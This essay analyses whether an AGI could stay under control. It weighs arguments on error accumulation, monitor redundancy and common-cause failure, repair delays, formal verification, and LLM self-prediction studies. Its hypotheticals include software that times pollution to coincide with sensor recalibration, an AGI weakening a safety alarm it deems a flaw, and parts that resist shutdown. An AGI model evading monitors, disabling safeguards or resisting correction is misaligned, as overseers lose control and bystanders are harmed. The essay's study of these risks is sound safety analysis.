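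Suppose the chip factory has many scheduling programs and copies whichever produces the most chips. One program happens to run the dirtiest processes while the river sensors are being recalibrated, so the AGI never has to halt its production. The program looks excellent, and within a year the AGI is using it in every factory it owns.

Ellen expects this process to favour whatever suits machines. Chip-making, for example, involves melting silicon at above 1,400 °C, which no person could survive. Selection would gradually change the planet to suit hardware, and people would die as a side effect. Ellen cites an estimate by Landry that this would take less than 500 years. Correction might make matters worse, because an AGI that removed every harmful variant it could detect would leave those it could not, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

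Petillo compares the rogue parts to cancer cells. The immune system destroys most of these cells before one escapes and kills the patient. He leaves open whether an AGI would do better than an immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its size and complexity.

An AGI might do better, because evolution requires copying with inherited differences. A bacterium passes on its mutations because its descendants are copies of it. An AGI could instead make every replacement part from one carefully checked master copy, so that a change which arose during use would disappear with the worn-out part. The AGI would still have to update the master copy as it learned, and harmful variants could get in then, but it could concentrate its checks on those updates instead of constantly watching every part. Dakara, a commenter who argued with Petillo and Landry at length, adds that even people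 do not always follow evolutionary pressures, since their birth rates have fallen although evolution favours having more children.

The conflict between what machines need and what people need is also less certain than it looks. Silicon melts inside furnaces, and people live near chip factories. Ellen grants that an AGI could control temperature and pressure locally, but he thinks its parts would need innumerable other conditions that it could not track. He does not list these conditions, and he could hardly be expected to, but without a list the premise is very hard to test.

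### How much anyone has proved

Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible. He and several commenters agree that it depends mainly on his fifth premise, that an AGI would need more control to preserve its goals than any system can have. When a reader asked where to find the proof of this premise, a defender replied that people first had to understand the argument's overall shape. That may be a reasonable way to teach a difficult argument, but it does not supply the proof.

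Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has collected results about what AI cannot do, takes a related position that is easier to defend. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control an AGI, and that computer scientists usually check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to build an AGI. That is reasonable when a mistake could kill everyone, but the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible. Ellen compares safe AGI to the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries, but he admits that it could turn out like the flying machine, which also seemed impossible until somebody built one.

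Ellen has pointed to a simple model that might make his case more precise. The model came up in the discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about a protest group. It uses the idea of "hashiness", the degree to which a process mixes up information the way a hash function does. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one letter of a document gives a completely different result.

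Suppose each of an AGI's plans consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, which gives about a million possible plans. If the dangerous plans are exactly those that open valve seven, a checker needs to look at only one choice in each plan. But if the link between plans and results is as scrambled as a hash function, knowing that one plan is safe doesn't help the checker predict whether a plan that differs by a single choice is safe. The checker may have no better method than working out the full result of every plan.

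The researcher Anders Sandberg has been working on a mathematical version of the argument. He represents the AGI and its safety system as functions with yes-or-no outputs. The functions differ in hashiness and in the size of the circuit needed to compute them. He wants to find out when no safety system of a given size could keep the AGI's outputs acceptable. When Ellen described the model, nobody had yet written it in mathematical notation, so it does not yet support any conclusion.

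A finished model would still not show how often small changes in the world have large, unpredictable effects. A cook who adds slightly too much salt gets a slightly saltier soup, whereas a programmer who mistypes one character may crash the whole program. An AGI might be able to stay safe by working mostly where small errors have small effects.

### Reasoning without simulating

Ellen argues that an AGI cannot act to prevent a likely failure that it cannot simulate. A critic in the discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* replies that one can reason about something without simulating it, and mentions logical induction as a way for a machine to reason about itself. Ellen asks whether that method accounts for a machine whose outputs change the environment it learns from.

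The critic's general point is sound even without logical induction. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure whatever the cause, so the engineer who fits it does not have to simulate every way the boiler could overheat. An AGI could protect itself similarly with limits on how much it may spend, build or release into a river. But a safety valve is no use against a carbon monoxide leak, which does not raise the pressure. Such limits work against unforeseen faults only when the faults cause harm by changing a quantity that somebody thought to measure.

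Dakara argued that an AGI does not need perfect foresight to do more good than harm. Landry accepted that it would not have to predict everything, but maintained that it could not predict some very important things, such as whether its own existence would lead to human extinction in the next few hundred years. To support this, he cited a mathematical result much like Rice's theorem, which does not rule out predictions about one particular program.

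### Whether errors accumulate

Another critic, in *What if alignment is not enough*, accepts that an AGI will make small errors but denies that they must build up until the whole system fails. The critic points out that people are flawed and limited, yet still run some complicated systems with very low failure rates.

Whether an AGI's errors build up depends on how fast they grow between checks and how much each check removes. Suppose that its behaviour drifts from its goals by one unit a week, and that a weekly check removes half of the drift so far. The total will approach two units but never exceed them. Without the check, it would reach 100 units after 100 weeks. Now suppose that existing drift causes more drift, so that the total triples between checks. Even if each check halves it, the drift still grows by half every week, and one unit becomes more than 50 in ten weeks.

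So correction works if it removes errors faster than the world amplifies them. Petillo makes a similar distinction with examples from physics. The random movements of molecules in a gas average out, so its pressure is easy to predict, but when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny measurement error can ruin a long-range forecast. An AGI's effects would presumably include both kinds. Ellen and Landry would have to show that the hard-to-predict kind includes errors that are both deadly and impossible to correct.

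Even a system that keeps its ordinary errors small might suffer a rare failure too large to correct. If the probability of such a failure is *p* at every step, the probability that it happens within *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which tends to 1 as *n* grows.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. If every self-modification carried a one-in-a-million risk of failure, a system that modified itself a thousand times a day would have about a 31 per cent chance of failing in its first year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, wrote in 2006 that one could prove safe AI impossible by showing that no AI could modify itself many times and still be known to have a low cumulative chance of failure.

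Eubanks points out that a falling risk can leave some chance of lasting for ever. This is true exactly when the sum of all the risks is finite and no single step is certain to be fatal. A risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year meets this condition, since the total is only 2 per cent.

A risk that falls more slowly may make failure certain in theory but hardly matter in practice. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so the system will fail eventually, but the chance that it has failed would take nearly 10³⁰ years to reach one half.

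| Yearly risk of fatal failure | Chance of failure within 20 years | Within 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 2.0% | 39.4% | 100% |
| 1%, then halving every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 3.5% | 6.6% | 100% |

The first and last systems in the table are both certain to fail eventually, but one is about six times as likely as the other to fail within 500 years. We could therefore learn little about the next few centuries from a proof that failure tends towards certainty, unless the proof also gave a rate.

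Nobody has measured that rate for an AGI, which could learn only from failures that it survived.

### Margins and backups

The critic who denied that small errors must build up also suggests that an AGI could prevent such a buildup by taking on tasks well within its abilities and using some of its resources for backups. Because designing these protections takes intelligence, the critic expects control to be easier for a more intelligent system.

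Ellen replies that backups work well for aircraft partly because their software does not constantly change. He also thinks that errors become harder to define at higher levels of a system. If a single bit in a computer's memory flips, comparing the memory with a spare copy will reveal the error. A corrupted message needs a different check, and a virus needs another. In a large neural network, a harmful change may look like any other result of learning, and nobody has a correct copy to compare it with. An AGI could keep an old version of itself as a backup, but restoring that version would lose whatever the AGI had learned since.

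Another reply concerns scale. People run fairly safe airlines, but an AGI that shaped world events would have to control much more. A defender of the argument adds that safeguards fail even in aviation, as when a Boeing aircraft lost a door panel in flight despite the rules for inspecting it. Petillo expresses the problem of scale in a formula,

*y* = *x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ,

where *x* is the AGI's capability and *y* its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent *a* represents how fast the power of its control system grows with capability, and *b* how fast the number of things it has to control grows. If *b* is larger than *a*, the effect is harmful whenever *x* is above 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, for example, an AGI with a capability of 0.5 has a small good effect of 0.125, and one with a capability of 2 has a harmful effect of −4.

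The formula shows what the two sides disagree about but does not settle it. If *a* is larger than *b*, a capable AGI becomes safer as it grows. Petillo treats whether *b* is larger as an open question, and says he could not follow the control theory that is supposed to prove it. The exponents also may not be fixed. An AGI might choose to devote half of its resources to safety instead of a tenth, or stop growing when it noticed that its control was falling behind. Petillo replies that an AGI that stopped growing below the danger point would be too weak to prevent other disasters, including the construction of a less careful AGI.

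### Monitors that miss the same fault

Several critics suggest dividing the AGI so that its parts can check one another. One compares this to a democracy, where a single mad citizen can do less damage than a mad dictator. Dakara proposes monitors that watch each other and the rest of the system, and vote on whether to repair a suspected fault. In another version, a hundred separate layers of defence guard the AGI's values. If evolution corrupts one layer, the other 99 report it and the AGI replaces it.

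These proposals can be very effective if the monitors fail independently. If five such monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

However, the monitors may share a weakness, which can lead to a common-cause failure. They may, for instance, have all learned from the same data, which contained no example of a certain kind of fault. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects all of them, about one fault in 100 will escape, a thousand times more than before. Adding 95 more monitors with the same weakness, to reach Dakara's hundred layers, would barely improve this.

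The faults that escape would also be atypical. In this example, all the monitors miss more than 99.9 per cent of them for the same reason, so the AGI would get almost no warning from disagreement among its monitors. If faulty parts can copy themselves, these are also the faults that will spread. Ellen adds that one part of the system might take over another, which would make their failures dependent even if they had been independent at first.

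The figure of one in 100,000 also assumes that the AGI acts whenever any single monitor raises an alarm. If it waits for three of the five to agree, a fault escapes whenever at least three miss it, which happens about once in 117 times even if the monitors are independent. But majority voting greatly reduces false alarms. If each monitor wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless changes, letting any one monitor stop a change will block about 23 per cent of them, whereas majority voting will block about 0.1 per cent. An AGI might sensibly let one monitor pause an action but require a majority before rewriting any code.

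Dakara suggests making the monitors different from one another, which is the right response to failures with a common cause. They could use different methods, learn from different data and run on different hardware. But they would still be watching the same AGI in the same world, and if one AGI designed them all, they might miss the same problems it does. This makes their independence hard to establish.

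### Safety for decades

Dakara also questions why an AGI should have to stay safe forever. It might spend twenty years giving people technology that would help them survive, and then destroy itself. Dakara argues that the fair comparison is with what would happen to humanity without an AGI. If people would otherwise die out in 50 years, an AGI that kept them alive for a trillion years before something went wrong would be well worth building.

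This is a good reply to an argument that depends on infinite time. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, an AGI that retired after twenty years would have a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal failure. But Petillo says that the argument does not rely on infinite time, and Landry's estimate of less than 500 years is short enough to matter. The reply therefore depends on the yearly risk being low, and that risk could be much higher than 0.1 per cent, particularly at the beginning.

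Landry also doubts that the retirement would go as planned. Part of the AGI might have developed a tendency to preserve itself, or other AGIs might have stayed. Dakara answers that a well-meaning AGI would have prevented people from building the others and would replace any part that resisted. Landry dismisses this as a fairy tale in which a white knight always saves the day. He has a point, since Dakara seems to give the AGI a new ability in response to each objection. But Landry likewise assumes that attempts to contain a harmful tendency will always fail. Even if the AGI retired successfully, a society that had forgotten how to run its own power stations could have difficulty coping.

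### Whether a well-meaning AGI would see the danger

If people can work out that an AGI will become dangerous, a well-meaning AGI should be able to work it out too. One commenter in *What if alignment is not enough* illustrates this with a villager devoted to protecting his neighbours. A werewolf bites him, and a shaman tells him that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone. There is no cure, and no cage will hold him. The villager would kill himself to save the others, and in the same way an AGI that cared about people would shut itself down.

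Landry objects that the story assumes what it is supposed to prove, which is that an AGI could care about people and reliably protect them. He adds that an AGI that discovered it could not remain compatible with human life might give up that goal and pursue its others.

The commenter has the stronger argument in the first exchange. Ellen and Landry claim that an AGI would become dangerous whatever its original values were, so a critic may assume good values and ask what would follow. Landry's second point is more substantial, but it requires the AGI to have other goals that it values above human lives, whereas a villager who learned that he was about to kill his neighbours would not normally just turn to other pursuits.

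Ellen thinks the two sides mean different things by a well-meaning AGI. People might build one that pursues the goals they gave it in the situations they had in mind, but it would be much harder to build one whose every part worked for people's good in every situation. The villager in the story cares about his neighbours in the second sense.

Timing is another difficulty. The villager learns of the danger before the full moon, while he is still himself. An AGI whose values drifted gradually might have no such moment, since it would judge each small change by values that had already changed a little. Petillo points out that an AGI could easily shut down while still in a laboratory. If it had already spread across the world, the parts that were hardest to switch off would survive the attempt and be the only ones left running. The AGI's foresight would help only if it came before deployment,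 or at least before many parts could resist.

Dakara suggests that an AGI might also take less drastic measures, such as making itself simpler, ceasing to modify itself or removing the parts most likely to go wrong. Petillo asks at what point it would then stop being an AGI. Dakara does not mind what anyone calls the result, as long as it does people good.

### What an AGI would count as a flaw

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book that *If Anyone Builds It* accompanies, object that an AI would repair only what it regarded as flaws, and that it might regard even a safeguard as one. This objection does not require a limit on control or a gradual drift in the AGI's values.

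For example, the designers of the chip factory might install an alarm that halts production for a day whenever dead fish appear in the river. It goes off four times a year, and three of these are false alarms. The designers think a clean river is well worth the three lost days. An AGI that cares mainly about chips will correctly find that the alarm stops production for four days a year, and will repair it by making it less sensitive, testing the change and installing it on schedule.

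Greater intelligence would not necessarily change the AGI's mind. It might understand why the designers wanted the alarm without sharing their aim, just as a burglar understands why people lock their doors. Hibbard's proof that an idealised agent would not choose to change its own goals is reassuring if those goals are good, but it also suggests that an agent with bad goals would keep them and might treat any attempt to correct them as damage.

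This problem calls for different safeguards from those that protect against drift. Monitors that compare an AGI with its original design are useful if that design was good, but if the original goals were wrong, the monitors will preserve the mistake. Monitors that the AGI designed for itself would probably judge flaws by the AGI's own standards. People would therefore need some power to decide what counts as a flaw and to reject repairs that the AGI considers improvements. Human review takes time, however, and some repairs may come too late if they have to wait for approval.

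## How long a repair takes and what it costs

Several things besides human approval can delay a repair. An AGI might think thousands of times faster than its engineers and still have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish, a spare part to arrive or a rare fault to happen again. It would also have other uses for its computers, so it would have to decide which faults were worth working on.

### Which parts of a repair are thought

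Design is the only stage of a repair that consists mostly of thought, so a faster mind would shorten it the most. Diagnosis needs observations as well as thought. An AGI could read a year of a factory's records in seconds, but if a pump sticks about once a week and nobody recorded the pressure last time, the next clue may be a week away. The AGI could avoid some of these waits by recording more than it expects to need, or by provoking the fault where that is safe.

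How long testing takes depends on what is being tested. Engineers can run a program on a thousand computers at once and speed up the simulated clock, so that a month passes in an hour. They can't do this with a rubber seal that may crack after a month in solvent. Heating the seal makes it age faster, but then they have to check whether heat damages it the same way time does.

Installation time varies just as much. Copying a corrected file to a thousand computers may take a minute, while replacing a thousand valves may take a crew all summer. Some programs, such as one that controls a patient's ventilator, are also difficult to replace while they are running.

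A repair may also fail, and engineers then have to start again. In February 1989 a prototype of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft, crashed on landing because its control program became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) reports that engineers redesigned and retested the program, but a Gripen with the new design had an accident in August 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign worked. If each attempt at a 28-hour repair has a 70 per cent chance of success, and engineers must start again after every failure, the repair will take 40 hours on average.

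### A tank that slowly overheats

Suppose an AGI runs a chemical plant, and a fault in its control program leaves a tank a hundredth of a degree too warm. Warmer liquid reacts faster and gives off more heat, so the error doubles every 2 hours. The tank may burst when it is ten degrees too warm. That is a thousand times the original error, so reaching it takes about ten doublings, or 20 hours.

The AGI notices the error at once. It needs 3 hours to find the fault and write a correction, 24 hours to test the correction on a small copy of the tank, and 1 hour to install it. The whole repair takes 28 hours, and the tank may be destroyed by then.

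If the AGI thought 100 times faster, its 3 hours of thought would shrink to less than 2 minutes, but the chemicals in the test tank would still take a day to react. The repair would take about 25 hours, which is still 5 hours too long. Even instant thought would save only the original 3 hours, because speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law.

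A stopgap can work even when faster thinking would not. If the AGI closes the tank's feed valve within an hour, the error will have grown only to 0.014 degrees. If closing the valve also stops the reaction, the AGI can take as long as it needs for the repair, though the plant will make nothing in the meantime. A partial stopgap might be enough. For example, if halving the feed made the error double every 4 hours instead of every 2, the tank would not reach the danger point until about hour 39.

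| Response | Repair finished after | Error reaches 10 °C after | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair | 28 hours | 20 hours | No |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 25 hours | 20 hours | No |
| Testing cut to 12 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours | Yes |
| Feed halved after 1 hour | 28 hours | 39 hours | Yes |
| Feed closed after 1 hour | 28 hours | Never | Yes |

Fast thinking still helps in choosing the stopgap, since closing the wrong valve could make matters worse. Good instruments help too, because with a thermometer that registers only errors above a tenth of a degree, the AGI would lose more than 6 of its 20 hours before it knew anything was wrong.

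### Correcting an error after a delay

Shutting off the feed is expensive, so plants normally correct small errors while they run. A simple controller measures the temperature and adjusts the cooling in proportion to the error, a method called proportional feedback. If its measurements are out of date, it may keep cooling a tank that is already cold enough. People overcorrect in the same way in an unfamiliar shower when the hot water takes several seconds to arrive.

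Let *x* be the error, *p* the rate at which it grows if left alone, *k* the strength of the correction and τ the delay before a correction acts. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *p x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − τ).

The correction must be stronger than the growth, so *k* has to be greater than *p*. But if *k* is too large, the controller overreacts to old measurements. While the error is changing slowly, *x*(*t* − τ) is roughly *x*(*t*) − τ d*x*/d*t*, which turns the equation into

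(1 − *k*τ) d*x*/d*t* = −(*k* − *p*) *x*.

When *k* is greater than *p*, the error shrinks only if *k* is also less than 1/τ. Both conditions can hold only if *p*τ is below 1.

This derivation is approximate, but Hwang and Hwang obtain the same limit exactly in *On Stabilization of First-Order Plus Dead-Time Unstable Processes Using PID Controllers*. An error that doubles every 2 hours has a growth rate of about 0.35 per hour, so the delay must be less than about 2.9 hours. If the controller depends on samples that a laboratory takes 4 hours to analyse, no choice of *k* will keep the tank stable.

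Prediction can offset some of the delay. Hwang and Hwang show that a controller that also reacts to how fast the error is changing can cope with almost twice the delay, or about 5.8 hours. The rate of change is a crude forecast. An AGI could do better by using a model of the tank to work out the present temperature from an old measurement and the corrections it has made since.

But it could not correct for a disturbance it could not foresee. If a hose bursts and nudges the temperature, the error will grow by a factor of e^(*p*τ) before any correction acts. After a delay of 6 hours, the error will be eight times its original size. After 28 hours, the time the tank's full repair takes, it would be more than 16,000 times as large if the growth continued unchecked.

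A related limit applies to measurement errors. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) analyses a linear model of someone balancing an upright stick on one hand. It proves that in the worst case every possible controller amplifies measurement errors by at least e^(*p*τ), where τ is the person's reaction delay and *p* is larger for shorter sticks because they fall faster. With a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, this minimum is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick with its weight at the top and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre one.

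The minimum amplification also depends on what the controller measures. In the same model, it triples when the controller watches a point three-quarters of the way up the stick instead of the top. A better controller cannot overcome these limits, but an AGI could loosen them by shortening the delay, slowing the growth of errors or measuring something more informative.

### Limits in the equipment

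A feedback controller that suppresses slow disturbances must amplify some faster ones, and the trade-off is worse if the system is unstable. Stein, an engineer who worked on aircraft controls, compares the controller's designer to somebody digging a ditch, who has to put the soil somewhere. He gave his paper as a lecture in 1989 to warn colleagues that sophisticated design software could hide such limits.

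Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, errors in its pitch could double in about an eighth of a second. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommends equipment that behaves predictably up to frequencies at least ten times the growth rate of errors. The X-29's structure and computers limited it to less than seven times. Several teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. It completed 374 test flights without incident, so a system can work with thin margins, but it is less able to handle unexpected conditions.

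Weak equipment can also bring the deadline forward. Suppose the tank's cooler can remove the extra heat from an error of at most two degrees. Full cooling can't bring down a larger error, so the AGI has about 15 hours to begin cooling instead of 20, unless it has another way to stop the reaction. Similarly, moving the control rods at full speed wasn't enough to save the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. Stein estimates that its power was doubling in less than half a second at the end. He thinks the plant's automatic shutdown circuits would have acted in time, but the operators had switched some of them off.

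### How many tests it takes

The AGI allowed itself a day to test its correction on one small tank. A successful test would show that the correction can work, but very little about how often it will fail. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simple statistical rule for this to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If a failure has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. A surgeon who has lost none of her first 100 patients may still have a death rate of nearly 3 per cent.

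The rule follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *f* in each independent trial, the probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For small *f*, this falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*f*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below *f*, an engineer needs about 3/*f* trials with no failures.

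| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure | Time at one trial a minute | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 50 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 5.7 years | 50 hours |

Each tank trial takes a day, so running the smaller set in one test tank would take more than eight years. A single successful trial rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Engineers who trust a repair after one good test are relying mostly on what they already know about chemistry and similar repairs. That may be reasonable for a new gasket, but it is less so for an AGI that has just changed in a way nobody has seen before.

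Running more copies helps only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand copies that receive the same input and fail under the same conditions amount to one trial. An AGI might find a fault sooner by choosing harder trials than ordinary use would provide and by learning from near misses as well as failures. With harder trials, though, the simple calculation would no longer give the failure rate in ordinary use.

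### Proof instead of trials

For software, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace millions of trials. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of code.

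Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that designing and writing the small seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, while proving it correct took about 20. About 9 of those person-years went into general tools and methods, and 11 into the proof for seL4. The total cost was $362 per line of code. They expected that a second team using the same tools could build and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, for $127 per line.

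Unlike a chemical test, a proof consists almost entirely of thought and computation. An AGI that worked 100 times faster than people would finish the 11 person-years of work in about six weeks. An ordinary computer could then check the proof automatically. For faults in software, greater intelligence might therefore shorten testing as well as diagnosis and design.

A proof covers only what its assumptions and specification describe. Klein and colleagues also proved that seL4 keeps information confidential, but their models did not include time, so the proof does not rule out leaks in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes to run. An AGI might prove that its control program always signals the feed valve to close at 80 degrees, but it would still need physical tests to find out whether the valve sticks at that temperature.

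### Deciding what to think about

An AGI that spent one second on each of a million possible faults would need more than eleven days to consider them all. Considering every pair would take nearly 16,000 years, or about 160 if it thought 100 times faster. It would have to leave most combinations unexamined, and choosing which ones to examine would also take time.

Computer scientists call reasoning about what to reason about metareasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed an influential theory of it in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action with costs and benefits. Its value is

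the expected value of the action chosen after computing − the expected value of the best action now − the cost of the delay.

A computation that could not change the AGI's choice of action is therefore worth nothing, however interesting its result.

Suppose a reading from the tank has a 5 per cent chance of indicating a real fault. Closing the feed costs £20,000 in lost production, and an explosion would cost £1 million. If the AGI has to decide now, it should close the feed, because leaving it open has an expected cost of £50,000. But if an hour's thought would reveal whether the fault is real, the AGI would close the feed only 5 per cent of the time, at an average cost of £1,000, saving £19,000. It should therefore think first if it has 20 hours to spare. If a real fault would make the tank explode within the hour, thinking first would have the same £50,000 expected cost as leaving the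 feed open, so the AGI should close it immediately.

Calculating the exact value of every computation would often take longer than doing the computations. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as considering one computation at a time and estimating its value from how often similar computations had changed a decision before. They applied these approximations to game-playing programs, which must choose which moves to examine further.

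These approximations can lead an AGI to miss its own faults. If a pump and a valve are dangerous only in combination, checking either one may seem pointless, so a system that judges each check separately may skip both. Past experience is also a poor guide to a kind of failure that has never happened. An AGI might reserve some time for checks that seem unlikely to find anything, but it would have no reliable way of knowing how much.

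### What limits better prediction

An AGI could try to become better at forecasting instead of choosing among its forecasts. Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that there is a limit to how much a system can improve its forecasting by modifying itself. He is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI might improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, but the reply applies equally to an AGI trying to foresee its failures.

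Benthall represents prediction with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*).

A system could improve its use of this formula in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, until its results are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior probabilities, *P*(*H*), but Benthall points out that it has no intelligent way to choose these without data. Or it could get better data, which usually requires it to interact with the world.

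Suppose the AGI believes on all the available evidence that a pump has a 1 per cent chance of being cracked. Repeating a correct calculation will give 1 per cent again. But if a pressure test detects 90 per cent of cracks and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound pumps, a positive result raises the probability to about 15 per cent. The AGI might plan the test in a microsecond, but it has to wait for somebody to carry it out.

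Benthall also offers a model in which each improvement makes further improvement harder. If *I* is intelligence and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*)/(*cI* + *d*).

The numerator represents the effort put into improvement, and the denominator represents the resistance to it. As *I* grows, the rate of improvement approaches the constant *a*/*c*, so intelligence rises steadily instead of exploding. This would happen if, for instance, a system made the easy discoveries first.

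The four limits are real, but Benthall does not show how close an AGI would be to any of them. A system that now calculates badly could improve a great deal before it calculated perfectly. It might also find an overlooked warning in data it already had. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. It is a reason for an AGI to keep collecting data about its own failures, since some of those data will take months to arrive however well the AGI thinks.

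### Repair and other goals

An AGI that could repair a fault might still decide that the repair was not worth the computing time. Suppose it runs a factory and can use some of its computers to look for faults. Using a tenth of them cuts expected losses from accidents from £10 million a year to £4 million, and using a second tenth cuts the losses to £3 million. Each tenth would otherwise have earned £2 million a year from production. An AGI that counts only the owner's money will therefore stop at one tenth.

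But if accidents cost the neighbours four times as much as they cost the owner, the second tenth prevents £5 million of harm for £2 million. An AGI that ignores the neighbours' losses will still skip these checks. The people who set its goals could change the decision by making the owner pay for all the damage, or by requiring a minimum amount of computing for safety. The AGI cannot decide to skip a fixed minimum when it is busy, but the minimum may be too low.

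A fault may also have to wait while the AGI repairs others. If five new faults appear each week and the AGI can repair only four, the backlog will grow by about 50 a year. Repairing the most dangerous faults first limits the harm, if the AGI can tell which ones they are.

### When a system changes faster than anyone can test it

A test result applies to the version that engineers tested. Leading AI companies now release new models every few months, and an AGI that kept learning would change much more often. Suppose it modified itself every hour, and engineers could run one trial a minute on each of 1,000 copies. In an hour they could complete 60,000 trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 20,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 50 hours. By then the AGI would have changed 50 more times, and each change would have added to the cumulative risk.

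Engineers could save time by testing 50 changes together. If the combined version failed, they might need six more rounds of tests to find the change responsible by repeatedly halving the group, and more still if a combination of changes caused the failure. They could also test only the parts that a change affected, but those parts may be hard to identify in a large neural network.

The developers of seL4 have dealt with a milder version of this problem for years. Whenever they change the kernel, they must redo the parts of the proof that the change affects, which a computer identifies automatically. Klein and colleagues report that small improvements that took about a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. A larger change, to speed up messages between programs, took five person-months to verify. The developers try out new code in a separate experimental version and discuss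 the proof before adding the code to the main version. As a result, the verified kernel lags behind unverified versions. At the time of the paper, it needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a message in the best case, while the fastest unverified version needed 188.

For a microkernel, that is a modest burden in exchange for a proof. The burden could be much greater for an AGI whose competitors did not wait for their tests. The AGI could stop changing until its tests caught up, much as some laboratories paused training in 2026 to strengthen their safeguards.

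If AI speeds up writing code more than verifying it, the lag will grow. Suppose an AI wrote small changes to seL4 100 times faster, while people still verified them at the old speed. A small change would then take about a quarter of an hour to write and two or three days to verify, so verification would take 200 to 300 times as long as writing.

Researchers are also trying to automate proofs. *PROMISE* (2026) describes an AI method for writing them and its evaluation on 223 theorems from the seL4 project. It notes that a useful proof has to remain valid as the surrounding code changes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two reasoning models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem after about a minute of reasoning, although both identified the kind of proof required. This is limited evidence because it covers only one theorem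 and a short attempt, and newer models may do better. Even if AI could write every proof perfectly, the engineers would still have to wait a day for the test tank.

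## Experiments on whether AI models can predict their own failures

An AGI can start repairing a fault early only if it predicts the fault or notices it quickly. The theorems about self-prediction don't establish how many of its own failures a system would miss. Researchers have begun to measure this in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a model whether it will succeed at a task, or how it will behave in a given situation, and compare its prediction with what happens.

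### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives itself an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems and solves 80 of them, it is perfectly calibrated. If it solves only 50, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. To calculate a common measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort the forecasts into bands, such as 70 to 80 per cent, and average the gaps between stated and actual success. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

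Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities of success to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A model can have either ability without the other. The model that said 80 per cent for every problem has an AUROC of only 0.5, so its forecasts can't help anyone decide which problems to give to a person. Another model might say 99 per cent for every problem it will solve and 95 per cent for every problem it will get wrong. It is badly overconfident about its failures, but its AUROC is 1, and anyone who has compared its past forecasts with its results can treat "95 per cent" as a warning. Overconfidence is therefore easier to correct than poor discrimination, at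 least while the model and its tasks stay the same.

### Forecasts before a task begins

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

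More capable models were not generally better forecasters. Among the Claude models, calibration and discrimination improved with general ability, but most of them still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short task before "predicting" its success. The experiment therefore measured quick judgements, and models might do better with time to think.

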